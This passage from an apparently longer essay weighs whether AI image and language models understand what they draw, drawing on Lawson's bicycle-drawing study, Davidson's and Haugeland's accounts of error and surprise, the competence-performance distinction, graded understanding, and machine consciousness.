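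The kind of error is more informative. Most of the people who misplaced the chain made the same mistake, which suggests they had a definite but false belief about where it goes. They still drew the chain as a loop, while ChatGPT in 2025 drew one that didn't form a loop. Errors that no person would make show that the system draws differently from people, but the cause could be a lack of understanding or a fault in placing lines.

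The range of errors determines how far we can generalise from one answer. A person who gets the chain right will probably get the pedals right too, since only 3 to 11% of each of Lawson's groups misplaced the pedals in their drawings. With a model, one correct part is weaker evidence about the rest. But Lawson's task may exaggerate this difference. She supplied most of the bicycle and counted errors in only three parts, so her participants could not mislabel a spoke or draw a handlebar shaped like a saddle.

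A fairer comparison would give models Lawson's sketch and multiple-choice pictures, with several attempts at each. A model that chose the right pictures but drew the chain in the wrong place would probably have a drawing problem. A model that looped the chain around both wheels every time, and chose the matching picture, would seem to share a belief held by many of Lawson's participants. If a model's choices and drawings changed between attempts, there would be little reason to think it had a stable idea of how a bicycle works.

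## Whether noticing one's own errors is part of understanding

Lawson's diving accident and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can understand something and still miss a mistake about it. They don't rule out the weaker claim that a system unable to notice any of its own mistakes would understand nothing. The philosophers Donald Davidson and John Haugeland both defended claims of this kind, but only Haugeland's helps much in judging what a badly labelled bicycle shows about a model's understanding.

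### Davidson on surprise

In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson tries to explain what separates creatures that have beliefs from creatures that only respond to their surroundings. His central example is a missing coin:

1. Someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing.
2. They stop believing in the coin. That alone isn't surprise, because a person can lose one belief and gain another without comparing the two.
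3. Surprise also requires awareness of the contrast between the old belief and the new one, and so the thought that the old belief was false.
4. That thought is a belief about a belief. Anyone capable of surprise therefore has the concept of a belief, as something that can be true or false.

Davidson adds that any single belief depends on a large stock of others, and that no creature could have that stock without being open to such surprises. He concludes that surprise about some things is necessary and sufficient for thought. The teaching note *Donald Davidson* illustrates the contrast with a male wasp that mates with an orchid whose lip resembles a female wasp. The wasp is merely behaving, while a man who made a similar mistake would have a false belief.

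To meet this standard, a model that first reads an angle as 60° and later as 50° must treat the earlier reading as false and withdraw whatever it inferred from it, not just replace it. The model's wording is poor evidence that it does this, since models routinely write "let me check" and can admit to errors they didn't make. A remark that a diagram has turned into an unrelated picture is better evidence, and the largest thinking model in VisualSwap made such a remark about a third of the time without a user's request.

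If those remarks reflect a real comparison, a third of the time is enough for Davidson, who requires surprise only about some things. He is also trying to separate thinkers from non-thinkers, not people who understand bicycles from people who don't. One missed label on a bicycle is almost no evidence of whether a system is ever surprised.

Davidson says that making errors in calculation, or accepting a doctrine on poor evidence, is enough to show that an animal is rational. On his view, if the "rear brake" label is the model's own mistake, the model has thoughts. A critic who believes that the model understands nothing should therefore say that it made no mistake, and that the label is wrong only by the standards of the people who read it.

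Davidson's example of a heat-seeking missile could support that reply. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might explain its path by saying it wants to destroy an airplane. The explanation would work but be false, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson also says the missile lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinker must have. That point is harder to apply to current language models, and Davidson deliberately left open whether computers could be rational.

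### Infants and animals

Davidson's standard seems to exclude infants and animals. He argued that only creatures with language can have the concept of a belief, and he thought that only people have language. The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that "the concept of belief" can mean at least three things:

- Knowing that other people can have false beliefs. By the usual tests, children can do this at about four. But two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so having beliefs can't require it.
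- Grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Infants and other primates seem to grasp this without language.
- Attributing mental states to others. Low-ranking primates approach food near a dominant male only when he can't see it, so some animals seem able to do this too.

Roskies argues that no single meaning makes all of Davidson's premises true. The argument looks convincing only if the reader shifts from one meaning to another.

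Roskies's main evidence about surprise comes from an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with another toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Even if the infants were startled rather than surprised, as Davidson could reply, they must have expected two toys to be startled by one. Roskies thinks they must also have compared that expectation with what they saw and accepted what they saw as correct.

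This objection weakens Davidson's claim about language much more than his claim about error. Roskies finds it plausible that surprise and the concept of belief go together. If infants can register a failed expectation at five months, noticing mistakes is a more basic ability than Davidson thought, and its absence from a model would be more serious.

Her description of the infant also suggests a simpler standard for models, that they should trust the picture when it conflicts with what they expect. The models of 2025 usually failed to do this with pictures of five-legged animals. An infant does it without being asked, but the largest thinking model in VisualSwap mostly relied on its own earlier text unless a user asked it to check.

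### Haugeland on impossible results

In "Truth and Rule-Following", Haugeland argues that understanding an object means holding one's results answerable to it and refusing results that are impossible for an object of that kind. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains this in terms of two sorts of skill. Mundane skills produce individual results, such as identifying a part. Constitutive skills let one detect when results can't all be true together, so several findings can "gang up" on a mistaken one.

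Suppose a model reads the angles of a triangle as 60°, 70° and 60°. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but they add up to 190°, and the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180°, so at least one must be wrong. The sum doesn't show which one, so someone who understands triangles will measure the drawing again. A person who notices the total and carries on regardless can do the arithmetic but isn't treating the readings as measurements that have to fit the triangle.

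A model would therefore need to read the parts of a picture, know which combinations are impossible, and stop and look again when it finds one. Researchers could test this by showing a model a drawing of three gears, each meshing with the other two, and asking which way the third turns when the first turns clockwise. The correct answer is that none of them can turn, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions. This puzzle is well known, so a better version would hide a ring of five or seven gears inside a larger machine. Researchers should also give the test to people, because some who understand gears will miss the problem.

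ChatGPT partly met this standard with its coffee cup. It could tell that the holes and the coffee were incompatible, but it then presented another leaking cup without objecting. GPT-6 Astra came closer in an unfamiliar maze game, where it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. No published test seems to show whether it checks its own drawings in a similar way.

Haugeland's view supports the argument from unnoticed errors better than Davidson's does, because it concerns understanding of a particular subject. If a system regularly has incompatible readings of a bicycle and never flags the conflict, it lacks part of what it takes to understand bicycles. But this applies only when the system has the conflicting readings, and a model that never received its drawing or couldn't see where the label lines ended did not have them.

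However, understanding must require more than refusing impossible results. An accounting program rejects an entry whose debits and credits don't match, but it understands nothing about money. One could reply that the program doesn't investigate which figure is wrong, but an AI agent with access to the receipts often could. If understanding also requires the agent to care about getting the books right, a behavioural test may never show whether it understands.

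The standard may also be too demanding in some cases. A toddler knows that a cup holds milk long before they can say what would make a cup impossible. It seems more reasonable to say that the toddler understands cups a little than not at all.

### Competence and performance

The opposing case begins with a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", and the slip has some other cause. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

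Behaviour can hide competence for a long time. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them objects that float without support, they stare longer than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone thinks comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and he draws three rules from earlier experiments:

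- Give machines human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier call a cat a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes that fooled the classifiers also looked doglike to people.
- Give people machine limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the machines more often than chance.
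- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch reaches a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but the patches had been ones that suited people. With patches that suited the networks, their accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

A fair human comparison for an image generator that never receives its finished picture would be someone drawing blindfolded. To test whether people and models notice errors, researchers should give both the same finished drawing, the same instructions and the same time or number of attempts. Marcus's claim that mechanics would see the faults at once compares experts looking at a drawing with a system that may not have received it.

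Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, draw the distinction without relying on what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight". This assumption overlooks at least three kinds of obstacle, most of which have plausible counterparts in the picture cases.

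| Obstacle | Example from text | Possible case with pictures | A way to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task demands an extra ability | A model does worse at saying which of two sentences is grammatical than at giving the grammatical one a higher probability | A model knows which part is the ear but draws the label line badly | Take the ear's coordinates from the model and draw the line with ordinary software |
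| The model can't do enough processing | A model first completes a sentence about jars wrongly, then correctly after more internal steps | A model gives a count without examining each item | Have it mark every item before answering |
| Another mechanism interferes | Memorised sums override a general method for addition | The usual four legs override a visible fifth | Remove cues that bring the usual number to mind |

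A model's written answer may not show its abilities, even in tests of understanding other minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that couldn't give its answer to a false-belief test in the required format, but may still have shown the ability being tested in the probabilities it gave to different completions.

Critics may also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers are sceptical of the machine's performance but much less so of the human performance they compare it with. Lawson's bicycle drawings help correct that imbalance. But *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that fairness could mean either excusing some errors in models, as we do in people, or counting people's errors against them, as Lawson did.

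### When every failure has an excuse

The weakness of this approach is that a defender can always suggest another obstacle, as a dispute about analogies shows. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match average people at puzzles such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool.

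That reply is legitimate because it can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model with a counting tool should solve the shuffled puzzles. If it still fails, the model's defenders have to give up that excuse, and each further excuse should make us more suspicious.

Firestone describes two cases in which a fairer test confirmed a real difference. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but this could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. In the other case, nine image-classifying networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight and an unfair choice of labels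 couldn't explain the result. These networks are far older than current models, but a failure that remains after researchers remove the plausible obstacles is still much stronger evidence of a real difference.

Four safeguards would keep claims of hidden competence testable:

- Researchers name the obstacle beforehand and remove it without giving away the answer. Printing a number on every shape does this for counting. Telling a model that its rear brake label is wrong does not.
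- They check that the same help wouldn't produce the improvement without the ability. Qwen gained about as much from a fake checker that always complained as it did from checking its own diagrams.
- They test successful instructions again on new material. If a model guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, it has only a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If researchers try ten different prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt reaches 15 rises to 19%.
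- They agree which result would count as a lack of competence.

Success after retraining is harder to interpret. Many older networks identified a cat with elephant-like skin as an elephant because they relied on texture. After researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was useless, the networks relied on shape. Firestone says the networks could always have done this, but their original training didn't require it. One could equally say they learned a new ability. If everything a system could learn counts as competence, almost no failure will count against it. A model that succeeds when asked a better question therefore gives stronger evidence of competence than one that succeeds only after retraining.

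Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside a model to find out why it failed. By their criterion, a task makes an auxiliary demand when the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. It isn't clear that VisualSwap meets this criterion, because the models failed largely by relying on their earlier reasoning, which is also part of how thinking models normally succeed.

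More fundamentally, we can't use the distinction to decide which abilities belong to the competence we are testing. Failing to check a drawing is an outside obstacle if we are testing whether a model knows what a brake does, but checking is part of the ability if we are testing whether the model treats its drawings as right or wrong depending on what real bicycles are like, as Haugeland requires.

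### Understanding in degrees and of different kinds

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, 2022) examines this disagreement between people who accuse sceptics of "AI denialism" and people who think that models learn the form of language without its meaning. The paper suggests that there may be distinct kinds of understanding with different strengths and limits, so a system could have one kind and lack another.

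*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) characterises understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of outside things and of the self. By this definition, a model could understand something about bicycles, such as that a brake pad must press on a moving part, without knowing something about itself, such as that it often puts labels in the wrong place. Such a model would draw confidently and miss its errors, which would make it a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

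*Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to measure. A subject is a set of questions, and an agent understands the subject if it can answer them satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so the paper uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far a random sample is likely to stray from the truth. One standard inequality of this kind, Hoeffding's, gives the number of questions needed as

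n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. To estimate a model's success rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs 738 questions. By the same formula, a list of 17 requests like Davis's guarantees a margin of only about 33 points, and that is if someone has chosen the requests at random.

On this definition, noticing errors is part of understanding only if the set includes questions such as "Is anything wrong with this drawing?" Whether to include them depends on what we want to measure. Explanations are also a problem for the definition. *Understanding Understanding* treats a good explanation as an answer to many similar, unasked questions, and the leaking cup example shows why that is unsafe with models.

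*Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) takes a more practical approach. It argues that we attribute understanding to other people because doing so helps us predict their behaviour without knowing what goes on in their brains. We can apply the same test to models. If we say that ChatGPT understands bicycles, we correctly predict that it can explain a brake but wrongly predict that it will label one. We would predict its behaviour more accurately with a narrower claim, such as that it can explain the parts but not reliably mark them. The obvious objection, illustrated by Davidson's missile, is that a useful attribution can still be false.

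Evidence about internal mechanisms can help with that objection, because it concerns how a system produces its answers as well as how well we can predict them. Beckmann and Queloz use such evidence to argue against treating understanding as all or nothing. Millière and Rathkopf add that a mechanism isn't defective just because it differs from the human one. A network that learned a general method of addition would be competent even if people add differently, while one that looked up memorised sums would not, because it couldn't handle new ones.

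The view that understanding comes in degrees is the most promising of the middle positions, but it needs to be specific. "The model understands bicycles to some degree" is compatible with almost any drawing. A more specific claim is that the model can identify brakes in unfamiliar photographs, predict what happens when a brake fails, and find a misplaced brake in its own drawing. These are separate predictions, and the last could be false even if the others are true.

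### Consciousness

Whether a model is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) distinguishes the two using the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Anyone who thinks a zombie can understand accepts that understanding doesn't require consciousness. Those who disagree can't judge understanding by behaviour alone, because a zombie would notice a mislabelled brake as often as a person would.

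*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Patrick Butlin and colleagues, 2023) lists properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious, according to various scientific theories. One is a mechanism that monitors the system's own perceptions and distinguishes reliable ones from noise. This property comes from a theory that a perception is conscious when such a mechanism accepts it as a reliable sign of the world.

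Missing a wrong label is weak evidence about this property. The monitor assesses whether a perception is reliable, not whether the conclusions drawn from it are right, so a model could see a gear clearly and still call it a brake. Confident descriptions of pictures that nobody sent are more relevant, because they suggest that a model either has no working monitor or doesn't use its output. Even these wouldn't show a lack of consciousness on this theory, since a monitor can make mistakes. When a person hallucinates, the monitor has wrongly classified something unreal as real, and the person has a conscious experience as a result.

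Catching an error is only weak evidence of understanding. The separate detector that Miah and colleagues built caught most mismatches between picture and question without needing to monitor any perceptions of its own. Such error detection doesn't justify concluding that a system is conscious or has moral status.
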